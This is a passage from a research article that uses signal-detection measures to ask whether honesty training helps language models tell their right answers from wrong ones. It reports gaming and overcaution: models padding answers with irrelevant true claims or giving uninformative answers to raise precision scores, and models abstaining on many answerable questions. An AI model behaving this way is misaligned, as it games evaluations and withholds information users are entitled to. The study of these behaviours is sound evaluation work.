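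This part of the argument concerns the criterion. Right-or-wrong grading favours a model that never abstains, however well it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Penalising errors would encourage it to abstain but would not by itself give it better evidence about which answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues' account of pretraining concerns discrimination more directly, because it says the original errors arise when false statements are hard to distinguish from true ones. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to check them.

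A model that knows more does not necessarily discriminate better between questions it can and can't answer. OpenAI notes that a small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out which ones it can answer.

### Half the questions unanswered

OpenAI illustrates the effect of grading with the results of two of its models on SimpleQA.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
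|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors as o4-mini, and its accuracy was only two percentage points lower. If it could have answered as many questions correctly as o4-mini, but had abstained at random on 52% of them, it would have got about 12% right instead of 22%. Under that assumption, its abstentions were selective.

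That condition matters a lot because nobody published what gpt-5-thinking-mini would have answered on the other 52%. The table shows the model's estimated hit and false-alarm rates for three possible levels of knowledge.

| Questions it would get right if it always answered | Right answers withheld (F) | Wrong answers avoided (H) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 8% | 66% | 1.79 |
| 30% | 27% | 63% | 0.95 |
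| 46% | 52% | 52% | 0 |

The last row is unlikely, since the model would need almost twice o4-mini's knowledge, but a modest difference in knowledge would halve d'. We also can't tell from this comparison whether training improved discrimination, because o4-mini abstained so rarely that its d' is unknown. It might have discriminated just as well if it had abstained more often.

The same problem affects claims about reasoning models. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, perhaps because reasoning helped them recognise what they did not know. But Liu and colleagues cite a result from AbstentionBench, a collection of about 35,000 unanswerable questions, that fine-tuning for reasoning worsens abstention by 24%. Either result could come from a change in discrimination, in the criterion or in both.

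### Training on "I don't know"

The simplest training method, refusal-aware tuning, became popular in 2024. In one version, R-Tuning, developers ask the model a large set of questions. They keep the correct answer as the training target where the model was right, replace it with "I don't know" where the model was wrong, and then apply ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Meta used a similar method, knowledge probing, for Llama 3. Other researchers used direct preference optimisation to train models to admit uncertainty rather than answer wrongly.

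The training targets contain information about what the model knows, so the model could learn to recognise its own uncertainty. It could also learn that "I don't know" is a common answer, or that it is the expected answer on certain subjects. Testing the model on new kinds of questions helps distinguish these possibilities. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning does not transfer easily to new subjects, and that fine-tuning can even weaken it.

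An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions, and tested it on trivia from TriviaQA. They tested R-Tuning and two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO-SE and their own FISCORE. GRPO-SE rewards a model for abstaining when its sampled answers to a question vary widely in meaning. FISCORE samples ten answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and has the model mark each answer "sure" or "unsure", where "unsure" counts as an abstention. It rewards the model for marking an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten answers agree with it, and "unsure" otherwise. It also rewards correct answers.

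The paper reports accuracy and two F1 scores, which are enough to work out H and F if no answers were newly correct. The last column shows how d' would change if 3% of the questions were newly correct.

| Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA | Right answers given | Known questions lost (F) | Unknown questions caught (H) | d' | d' if 3% newly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked to add "sure" or "unsure" | 51.7% | 7% | 35% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
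| R-Tuning | 26.3% | 51% | 73% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| GRPO-SE | 47.3% | 21% | 63% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| FISCORE | 61.7% | 5% | 50% | 1.7 | 1.4 |

R-Tuning abstained on twice as many unknown questions as the untrained model, but apparently only because it abstained far more overall. It did much better on Pararel itself, with a d' of about 1.7, which suggests that much of what the model learned there is specific to that kind of question. FISCORE abstained on more unknown questions than the untrained model without abstaining on noticeably more known ones. Its d' gain of about 0.6 is similar under both assumptions.

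*Purging the Gray Zone* tries to improve refusal-aware tuning by removing doubtful labels. Its method, GeoDe, trains a linear probe on a model's activations to predict whether the model will answer correctly, then fine-tunes the model on only the quarter of questions for which the probe is most confident. With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, GeoDe scored 77.1 and R-Tuning 74.4 on a measure that combines F1 scores for answering and abstaining. The improvement was larger on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries not used in training (64.0 against 58.7). The combined score depends on both criterion and discrimination, so the gains could come from either.

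### Abstaining on answerable questions

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned to abstain, using questions that a model answers from retrieved documents and its own knowledge. One, *Abstain-R1* (2026), learned through reinforcement learning to say what information is missing when it abstains. The paper reports more detailed results for the other two, called Trust-Align. The larger, with 7 billion parameters, correctly abstained on 89.7% of unanswerable questions, up from 57.0% before fine-tuning. But it attempted only 42.7% of answerable questions, while every model without this training attempted at least 78.7%.

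*DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning moves models "along the trade-off rather than beyond it". The larger model's rates support this. Its d' was at least 0.97 before training and 1.08 after, so it rose by at most about 0.1, while c fell by at least 1. The smaller model's hit rate rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, and its d' after training was also 1.08. Its d' before training could have been as low as 0.43, so the quoted figures don't rule out a real improvement.

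Both models were poor at choosing which answerable questions to decline. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model had correctly answered 49.1% of all answerable questions and 43.2% of those it later declined, so the questions it declined were only slightly harder for it than average. If a question counts as "known" when the model answered it correctly before fine-tuning, the smaller model declined about 50% of known answerable questions and about 63% of unknown ones, a d' of only 0.3. The larger model's d' was also 0.3. The training may have helped the models identify unanswerable questions, but they remained poor at recognising which answerable ones they would get wrong.

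### Checking an answer before giving it

In self-verification, a model checks its answer before deciding whether to abstain. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called VeriFY, which trains a model to answer a question and then ask itself a related one. The related question might rephrase the original or ask about something the first answer implies. The model answers it, then answers the original question again, and abstains if its two answers to the original question conflict.

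Some training examples contain false answers, because the model has to learn what to do about them. To avoid teaching these falsehoods, VeriFY omits them from the loss

L = −Σ log p(token | preceding text)

where the sum covers only tokens in steps without a false answer. The false answers stay in the text that the model reads, so it can still learn to detect the conflict.

Altinisik and colleagues compared VeriFY with knowledge probing and with self-consistency, which samples several answers from the original model and abstains when they disagree. Self-consistency is a useful comparison because it estimates how well the original model's uncertainty already separates right answers from wrong ones. The table shows results for one model on TriviaQA and averages across all eight models in the study, with d' and c recomputed from the published shares of each outcome.

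| | Known questions lost, Gemma-2-9B | Unknown questions caught, Gemma-2-9B | d', Gemma-2-9B | c, Gemma-2-9B | Average d' | Average c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge probing | 17.2% | 69.1% | 1.44 | +0.22 | 1.42 | +0.10 |
| Self-consistency, no training | 5.6% | 47.4% | 1.52 | +0.83 | 1.50 | +0.07 |
| VeriFY | 6.1% | 53.6% | 1.64 | +0.73 | 1.54 | +0.53 |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that knowledge probing reduces false answers mainly by abstaining more, while VeriFY removes them selectively. The difference looks smaller in the recomputed values. VeriFY's d' is at least as high as knowledge probing's in all eight models, but only by 0.12 on average, and much of its advantage comes from a higher criterion for abstaining. If knowledge probing kept its d' of 1.44 on Gemma-2-9B but abstained on only 6.1% of known questions, it would abstain on about 46% of unknown ones, compared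 with 54% for VeriFY. This change in criterion alone would raise knowledge probing's score on the paper's F1 measure from 86.4 to about 89.7, closing most of the gap to VeriFY's 91.1.

On average, VeriFY also discriminates hardly better than self-consistency, which samples several responses from the untrained model. But VeriFY needs only one response and behaves more predictably. The criterion for self-consistency ranged from −1.20 in one small Qwen model, which lost 73% of its known questions, to +0.93 in Gemma-3-12B. Leaving false answers out of VeriFY's loss also seems to affect mainly the criterion. When they were included, the average d' was 1.55 and the average c was +0.35.

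Another experiment suggests that the models did learn something about their own knowledge. Gemma-2-9B abstained on 16% of questions after training on examples it generated itself, but on only 1.5% after training on examples from Qwen2.5-7B. If the training had merely taught it to say "I don't know" more often, another model's examples might have worked just as well.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, all three approaches discriminated less well. The published scores imply that after knowledge probing, Gemma-2-9B lost 58% of its known questions and caught about 82% of the unknown ones, for a d' of roughly 0.7. After VeriFY, it lost 19% and caught about 50%, for a d' of roughly 0.9. Self-consistency again came close to VeriFY, with a d' of about 0.8. On unfamiliar questions, knowledge probing discriminated less well and had a lower criterion, as R-Tuning did.

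### Rewarding accurate confidence

Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning tries to change the incentive that Kalai and colleagues described. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, began by giving Qwen3-4B, a small model, a different threshold t with each training problem. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects

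p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. In theory, the model should learn to answer exactly when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

In practice, this training mostly made the model more conservative. It abstained too often even at t = 0, where abstaining can never score higher than answering, and the threshold in the prompt had little effect on its behavior. Wu and colleagues suggest that the constantly changing threshold made the reward too noisy to learn from.

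They had more success when the model always answered and stated its confidence p alongside. Its reward was

2pv − p²

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q. The model therefore does best by reporting its confidence honestly. A user can choose the threshold for abstention afterwards, which separates discrimination from the criterion.

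The researchers trained the model on mathematics problems and measured the area under the ROC curve for its stated confidence. They also trained a version rewarded only for correctness. The table gives each area with the equivalent d' in brackets.

| | Original model | Reward for correctness only | Reward for correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME (harder competition mathematics) | 0.715 (0.80) | 0.786 (1.12) | 0.902 (1.83) |
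| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.787 (1.13) | 0.877 (1.64) | 0.955 (2.40) |
| AIME 2025 | 0.836 (1.38) | 0.886 (1.70) | 0.951 (2.34) |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.561 (0.22) | – | 0.704 (0.76) |

A shift in the criterion can't explain these gains, because the area under the curve covers every possible threshold. Greater skill at mathematics probably explains some of them, since training for correctness alone produced about a third of the increase in d'. But on BeyondAIME the two trained versions had nearly the same accuracy (36.1% and 39.5%), and the version trained with the confidence reward discriminated much better.

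The SimpleQA result is the most relevant to honesty, because the model had trained only on mathematics. Its accuracy on these questions stayed about the same (6.2% before training and 5.8% after), so learning more facts does not explain why it discriminated better. Its discrimination was still too weak to be very useful, because to reject two thirds of its wrong answers, it would also have to reject more than a third of its right ones.

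The original model may also have had more information about its own errors than its confidence scores showed. It reported high confidence in most of its answers, right or wrong, so the scores did a poor job of separating the two, even if its activations or the agreement among its repeated answers would have done better. Wu and colleagues' training clearly improved the confidence the model reports. But they didn't compare that confidence with the original model's self-consistency, so the training may not have improved the underlying information about which answers are wrong.

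The same tests provide a small check on OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison. On the 100 problems in BeyondAIME, the area was 0.738 for o4-mini and 0.706 for GPT-5, a larger relative of gpt-5-thinking-mini. GPT-5 showed no advantage in discrimination, although results on mathematics may not predict results on factual questions well.

Models with better discrimination also gain more accuracy from abstaining. Cacioli found a rank correlation of 0.80 between how informative a model's confidence is about its correctness and how much its accuracy rises when it abstains on the less confident half of its answers.

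### Missing evidence in the prompt

*Compression-Aware Abstention* (Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari, August 2026) reports almost no loss of answers after honesty training. It studies software that saves memory by discarding parts of the text a model has read. If the software discards the words that contain the answer, the remaining text may still look complete. For example, one question asks who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The correct answer is Mike Medavoy, but when his name was missing from the text, the model without honesty training answered "Kevin Smith".

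The researchers trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5-7B on about 2,600 examples, teaching the model to give the correct answer when the words containing it remained and to refuse when they were missing. On 366 test examples with missing evidence, confident wrong answers fell from 232 to 7. When the evidence remained, the trained model gave at least as many correct answers as the untrained one in all eight comparisons, which covered four compression methods.

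Overall results on this test can mislead because the amount of text remaining strongly predicts the right response. A rule that ignored the content and abstained whenever less than 80% of the text remained would choose correctly between answering and abstaining 93% of the time, while the trained models gave the right response about 85% of the time. Examples that retained half the text are more informative because about half of them lacked the evidence. On these, a version trained with several compression methods responded correctly 69% of the time, compared with 54% for the original model when prompted to abstain if evidence was missing. Across all four compression methods, the trained model's advantage over the prompted model was 7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

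The difference was much clearer when 80% of the text remained. The prompted model abstained on 49% to 51% of questions whose evidence was still there, while the trained model abstained on 6% to 10%. Other experiments that deleted selected words showed that the model was responding to the missing evidence and not just to shorter text.

This is good evidence that training can teach a model when to abstain without making it abstain everywhere. But the evidence the model needed was in the prompt, which let the model check it and also kept the labels from becoming outdated. A model answering from memory has no such text, so the result may not apply to SimpleQA or TriviaQA.

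### Do models abstain more when errors cost more?

If a model already has useful information about its errors, honesty training might be unnecessary, and developers could just tell it how much an error costs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this in January 2026 with models that had no special training for the task. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −λ, with λ between 0.1 and 100. The best policy is to answer only if confidence is at least

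λ / (1 + λ)

which is 50% for λ = 1, 91% for λ = 10 and 99% for λ = 100.

The models kept answering nearly every question even at the highest penalties, including questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which they mostly got wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the best policy to the models' stated confidence. This greatly reduced the losses, which they take as a sign that the models' confidence is often useful but unused. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by penalty size, improved from −0.537 to −0.087. However, a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0, better than any of the ten models with this policy. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from abstaining more.

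Zong and colleagues got a different result by also rewarding abstention. Their prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile only above 70% confidence. It also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." On PopQA, a test of obscure facts, the share of questions GPT-5 mini attempted fell from 97% to 56%. Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining had the largest effect.

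The table compares this prompt with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and with a cut-off on the model's stated confidence. The labels come from the forced guesses, and d' and c are recomputed.

| GPT-5 mini on PopQA | Wrong answers caught (H) | Right answers withheld (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 87.7% | 53.2% | 1.08 | −0.62 |
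| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 63.6% | 19.2% | 1.22 | +0.26 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 66.0% | 17.8% | 1.34 | +0.26 |

The plain instruction moved the criterion too far, and the payoffs moved it more moderately. Discrimination differed much less than the criterion did, and the simple cut-off did at least as well as the full prompt. But on average across the three models tested, the full prompt did better than the cut-off at the same rate of answering.

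The two studies used different questions and payoffs, so we can't tell exactly why GPT-5 mini responded in one and not the other. Stating a reward for abstaining may work better than stating a penalty for errors. Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt has also had mixed results. Models abstained more as the threshold rose in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, but the model that Wu and colleagues trained with explicit thresholds largely ignored them. A large increase in abstentions after honesty training is weak evidence that the model has learned what it knows, because changing the prompt can sometimes produce a similar increase.

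Measurements inside models also suggest that they don't fully use their evidence about whether a question is answerable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly ten models favoured beginning a response with an answer rather than an abstention. This preference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average ROC area of 0.811, equivalent to a d' of 1.25. Yet the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

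Nguyen and colleagues traced the preference to a small share of the model's components, typically about 5%. Components that promoted answering acted in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier trained on these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, and wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. Some of this gain might come from just adjusting the cut-off between answering and abstaining, which the classifier was free to do. "Unanswerable" here also means that nobody could answer from the information given, which is different from a particular model not knowing a fact.

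### Two models with the same number of good answers

Results for two different models are harder to interpret than results for one model before and after training. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models to describe people, companies, paintings and other subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database. For two of the smaller models, the same share of responses matched the description of the subject.

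| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Response matches the subject | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Response does not match (hallucination) | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Abstention | 31.2% | 2.5% |

Robertson and colleagues take the equal match rates to mean that the models have equally broad knowledge, and attribute Llama's lower hallucination rate to its abstentions. If they are right, those abstentions were very well targeted. Gemma's responses matched in about 40% of the cases it attempted. If Llama would also have matched in 40% of cases if it had attempted every one, then by abstaining it withheld half of its bad responses and only about 1 in 40 of its good ones, which gives a d' of about 2.

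But Llama might know more than Gemma and abstain at random. When it responded, 56% of its responses matched. If it would have done equally well on the questions it declined, its abstentions carried no information about which questions it could answer, and its d' was 0. The published rates are consistent with both accounts and everything in between.

A match is also a loose standard for knowledge, because a response can resemble the description of the right subject and still get the details wrong. When Robertson and colleagues checked three specific facts in each matching response, about half of the facts were wrong or missing for both models. Forcing Llama to respond to the questions it declined would show how many good responses it had withheld. Testing whether honesty training improved its choices about which questions to answer would also require the same measurements from a version of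 Llama without that training.

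## Do long answers contain fewer falsehoods because they say less?

A model writing a biography can leave out a birth date it has low confidence in and still answer the rest of the question. A long answer may contain dozens of such claims, so honesty training can lead to fewer false claims in two ways. The model may leave out mainly the claims that would have been false, or it may leave out true and false claims alike.

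### Hits and false alarms for single claims

The earlier definitions still work if leaving out a claim counts as the "yes" response. The hit rate H is the share of false claims that the model leaves out, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of true claims that it leaves out. Both rates are calculated over the claims the model would have made if it had left nothing out.

False alarms, where a model withholds a true claim, are hard to count in long answers because the withheld claims don't appear in the text. When a model abstains on a whole question, researchers can make it guess and check the guess. To find what it left out of a biography, they would first need a list of all the true claims it might have included. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that it is usually impossible to list every claim an ideal answer should contain.

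One substitute is to choose a number K of true claims that would be enough and measure recall as the number of true claims divided by K, capped at 1. Another is to look at what the model knew before training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases part of its reward on verified facts that the original model could already state. The simplest is to count true and false claims before and after training, but this gives only the net change. A model that drops five true claims and adds five other true ones appears to have dropped none.

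### What factual precision measures

Most studies report factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. FActScore, a widely used method, splits a biography into single facts and checks each one against Wikipedia, as *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes. A later method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and searches the web for support. If S of an answer's T claims have support, its precision is S/T.

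Suppose an answer has 20 true and 10 false claims, and training shortens it in one of three ways.

| | True claims | False claims | Precision | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 20 | 10 | 67% | – | – | – | – |
| Unselective cut | 10 | 5 | 67% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Selective cut | 19 | 5 | 79% | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | +0.82 |
| Selective cut, lower criterion | 16 | 2 | 89% | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

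Precision stays the same after the unselective cut and rises after the selective one, as it should. But it rises again in the last row, where the model leaves out more and discrimination is practically unchanged. The diagnosticity ratio rises in the same way when eyewitnesses choose less often.

Precision can also rise without training. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that a model's biographies had a precision of 90.5% when it wrote about 500 words and 94.5% when its instructions asked for 100.

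Vague claims also raise precision, because "born in the 1950s" is easier to get right than an exact date and counts just as much. Giving only the decade may be right when a model is uncertain of the date, and *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) studies this kind of substitution. But a model that could have given the correct date gets the same credit for giving only the decade.

### Factuality tuning in 2023

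In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Llama models to prefer their more accurate answers. They sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them, and used the resulting pairs for direct preference optimisation.

One scoring method used FActScore. The other, which needed no outside source, turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a Llama model, and took the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence in the claim. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts in biographies of people who were not in the training data.

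| | Llama 1, correct | Llama 1, incorrect | Llama 2, correct | Llama 2, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before factuality tuning | 13.8 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Tuned with FActScore | 14.8 | 3.8 | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| Tuned with model confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 2.1 |

For Llama 1, tuning with FActScore and tuning with confidence gave similar precision, 81% and 78%. The FActScore model stated slightly more correct facts than before tuning, while the confidence model stated 23% fewer. The confidence model also stated 76% fewer incorrect facts, so its omissions were selective. If it added no new claims, its d' (discrimination) was about 1.4 and its c (response bias) was about 0.

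This d' measures how well the model selected what to leave out, not how much training improved its ability to detect its own errors. The confidence scores came from Llama 1 itself, so repeated sampling could already provide this information. Training enabled the model to use it in a single answer.

Human reviewers checked Llama 1's biographies against Wikipedia and found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85% after tuning with FActScore, so the gain was not just a quirk of how FActScore measures accuracy.

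### Rewards for detail

Later researchers used reinforcement learning, which can lead a model to shorten its answers because short ones score well. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models often learned to minimise errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent this. For an answer with S supported claims out of T, it is

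R = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over a reference model's. The first term also gives some credit for detail, because of the added 1. With no false claims, one true claim earns 0.5 and ten earn 0.91.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different weights. The table shows averages over six tests, and its last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

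| | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

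The main model, trained with the precision and judge terms, produced answers containing about 40 claims instead of 46. They had half as many unsupported claims and 23% more supported ones. If the model had simply left out more claims of every kind, the number of supported claims would have fallen. It did fall, to 17.5, after the supervised stage that came before reinforcement learning. That stage trained the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers and raised precision to 55.9%.

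The model in the third row has the highest precision and makes more supported claims than the main model, but GPT-4o judged its answers worst. It had learned to pad them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Counting true claims can therefore miss a loss of useful information, because irrelevant claims can replace the useful ones that the model leaves out.

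### Five methods on the same tests

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods and compared the results on common tests. Almost none of the methods significantly improved on the original model.

FAITH, one of the exceptions, had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the original model. Its biographies contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, down from 12.0, because training on short quiz answers had shortened them from 274 words to 3. On a set of everyday factual instructions, its precision was 10% if the researchers scored answers without checkable claims as zero, and 78% if they excluded those answers.

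FLAME, a method based on preference training, came close to the unselective cut in the invented example. Its biographies had 12% fewer supported claims and 17% fewer unsupported ones, and precision barely changed. If FLAME added no new claims, its d' was only about 0.25.

Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the large gains reported by Chen and colleagues. In their first run, biography precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. But they could train for only about 11% of the original steps, and they trained a small add-on instead of the whole model, so their result doesn't refute the published one.

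They also tested the released model for FactAlign, another of the five methods. It made 6% more supported claims per answer than its base model (32.4 instead of 30.5) and 19% fewer unsupported ones (12.0 instead of 14.7). This is a modest but selective improvement, although when they retrained a model with FactAlign themselves, the model got worse.

The scoring is a large source of uncertainty. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims, judging whether the evidence supported each one. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Many "unsupported" claims may therefore be true. If a model avoids obscure facts, the scoring would then count some omitted truths as omitted falsehoods because they are hard to confirm, which would inflate H and d'.

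### Training models to leave out what they get wrong

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a more direct method. It samples answers from a model, removes the false parts, and fine-tunes the model on what remains. In mathematics and coding, where each step depends on the one before, it replaces everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here".

At the most cautious setting reported, Llama 3 70B's average correctness across biographies, mathematics, medicine and coding was 87%, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Completeness, the share of the desired content that the model gave correctly, was 25%, about half the level after ordinary fine-tuning. These averages imply that the model left out roughly 92% of false content and 47% of true content, which gives a d' of about 1.5 and a c of about −0.7. The estimate is very rough, especially because a model can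 avoid many false steps in a mathematical solution by stopping once.

As a control in the same experiments, the researchers randomly cut the ends off training answers until their average length matched HALT's. HALT achieved a better combination of correctness and completeness than this and the other baselines in most cases, so shorter answers alone don't explain its results.

A model's confidence in each claim measures claim-level discrimination more directly. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained models to list claims with a confidence score for each before writing an answer. They first trained the scores to match whether the claims were correct. A later stage rewarded the claims themselves, with 0.4 points for a true claim and −0.6 for a false one. A claim with probability p of being true earns p − 0.6 on average, so the model should include it only if p is above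 60%. Changing the 0.6 penalty changes how likely a claim must be to be worth including. Users can also set their own cut-off on the confidence scores afterwards.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.541 to 0.667 on FactBench, a set of difficult user questions, and from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact, whose questions call for answers of several paragraphs. The corresponding d' values rose from about 0.15 to 0.61 and from about 0.33 to 0.62. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9% but the area fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676, so the model became much more accurate without getting better at ranking its claims by confidence.

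This comparison has two weaknesses. The original model's confidence came from the probabilities of its words, while the trained model's confidence came from the scores it wrote. The two models also made different claims. If training led the model to drop the claims it could most easily recognise as false, the remaining true and false claims would be harder to tell apart, and the area under the curve would understate the improvement.

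If the gains came from leaving out true claims, recall would fall. On a test with reference lists of relevant facts, Liu and Wang found that their method balanced accuracy and recall better than the original model did. A much higher penalty per claim made the model conservative and reduced its recall.

### Hedging instead of leaving out

A model can also keep a doubtful claim and add "I think" or "probably". Hedging a true claim does less harm than omitting it, because the reader still gets the information. Hedged claims are also easier to count than omitted ones, since they are still in the answer to check. H is now the share of false claims that the model hedges, and F is the share of true claims that it hedges.

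*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured both in short answers from five open models that were not told to express uncertainty. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gives a d' of 0.54 and a c of +0.95. They hedged too rarely, but a lower criterion alone would not have helped much, because hedging half of their wrong answers at the same d' would have meant hedging about 30% of their right ones.

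The models did no better when a question lacked necessary information. For instance, the researchers changed "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" to "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the models answered such questions anyway, they hedged more often on both wrong answers (27.3%, compared with 22.3% for the complete questions) and right ones (16.4%, compared with 8.2%). d' was 0.37, down from 0.63, though the difference could be due to chance.

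These answers were short, and *UNCLE* (2025) found that models expressed uncertainty more often in short answers than in long ones. To check whether a hedge in a long answer is justified, *LoGU* (2024) asks the model about the same fact in a separate short question. The hedge counts as justified if the model gets that question wrong. The same test can also identify true claims that the model hedged unnecessarily.

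Training can make models better at placing warnings on the steps that are wrong. Wu and colleagues, whose confidence training the previous section described, also trained Qwen3-4B to give a confidence score for each step of a mathematical solution, so that software could flag doubtful ones. The training data showed only whether the final answer was right. The method used the lowest step score as the confidence in the whole solution, which encouraged the model to give a low score to the step most likely to be wrong. The area under the ROC curve for single steps rose from 0.617 to 0.788, equivalent to an increase in d' from 0.42 to 1.13. This improvement did not come from better mathematics, since the share of correct steps fell slightly, from 55.8% to 53.7%.

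A version of HALT marks doubtful content as "Uncertain" instead of removing it. The unmarked content was about as accurate as answers from standard HALT, and the full answers were about as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment covered mathematics, medicine and coding but not biographies, where a model could add any number of claims marked as uncertain.

Misplaced hedges can still lead readers to reject true information, even when the AI has not left it out. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged an AI's statements in a dialogue. When the researchers hedged only the wrong statements, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct ones did not change significantly. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, 69% of the hedges were on wrong statements, and acceptance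 of the correct statements that were hedged fell from 87% to 49%.

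## Which published scores would reveal a moved criterion?

A model can raise its factual precision by leaving out more claims, even if it gets no better at spotting the false ones. Many published scores for refusals and abstentions have a similar weakness. To find out which, we can take the invented model from the start, hold its d' at 2, lower c from +0.5 to −0.5 and recalculate each score. Any score that improves under this change can improve without better discrimination. The last column shows the scores when d' rises to 3 and the model refuses no more harmless requests than before.

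| Score | Before | Criterion moved | Discrimination improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 69.1% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 93.3% | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| Mean of the two, equal weights | 81.2% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Mean with two thirds of the weight on refusals | 77.2% | 85.3% | 93.3% |

The equal-weight mean rises here only when discrimination improves, but that is partly because the two values of c happen to be equally far from the midpoint. If c had fallen from +1 to 0, the mean would have risen from 73.9% to 84.1% with d' still at 2. The refusal-weighted mean rises eight points even in this example, from extra refusals alone.

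### Harmful requests alone

Some widely used results still cover only harmful requests, so they can't reveal a moved criterion. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page has results for 81 models on 400 harmful requests. A classifier judges each reply safe or unsafe.

Small gaps between models are especially hard to interpret. *A Safety Report* ranks GPT-5.2 first on standard safety benchmarks, with an average "safe rate" of 91.59%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 88.06%. If these were refusal rates on a single set of harmful requests, a difference of 0.2 in c would explain the gap, and a blank image shifted c by twice that on average.

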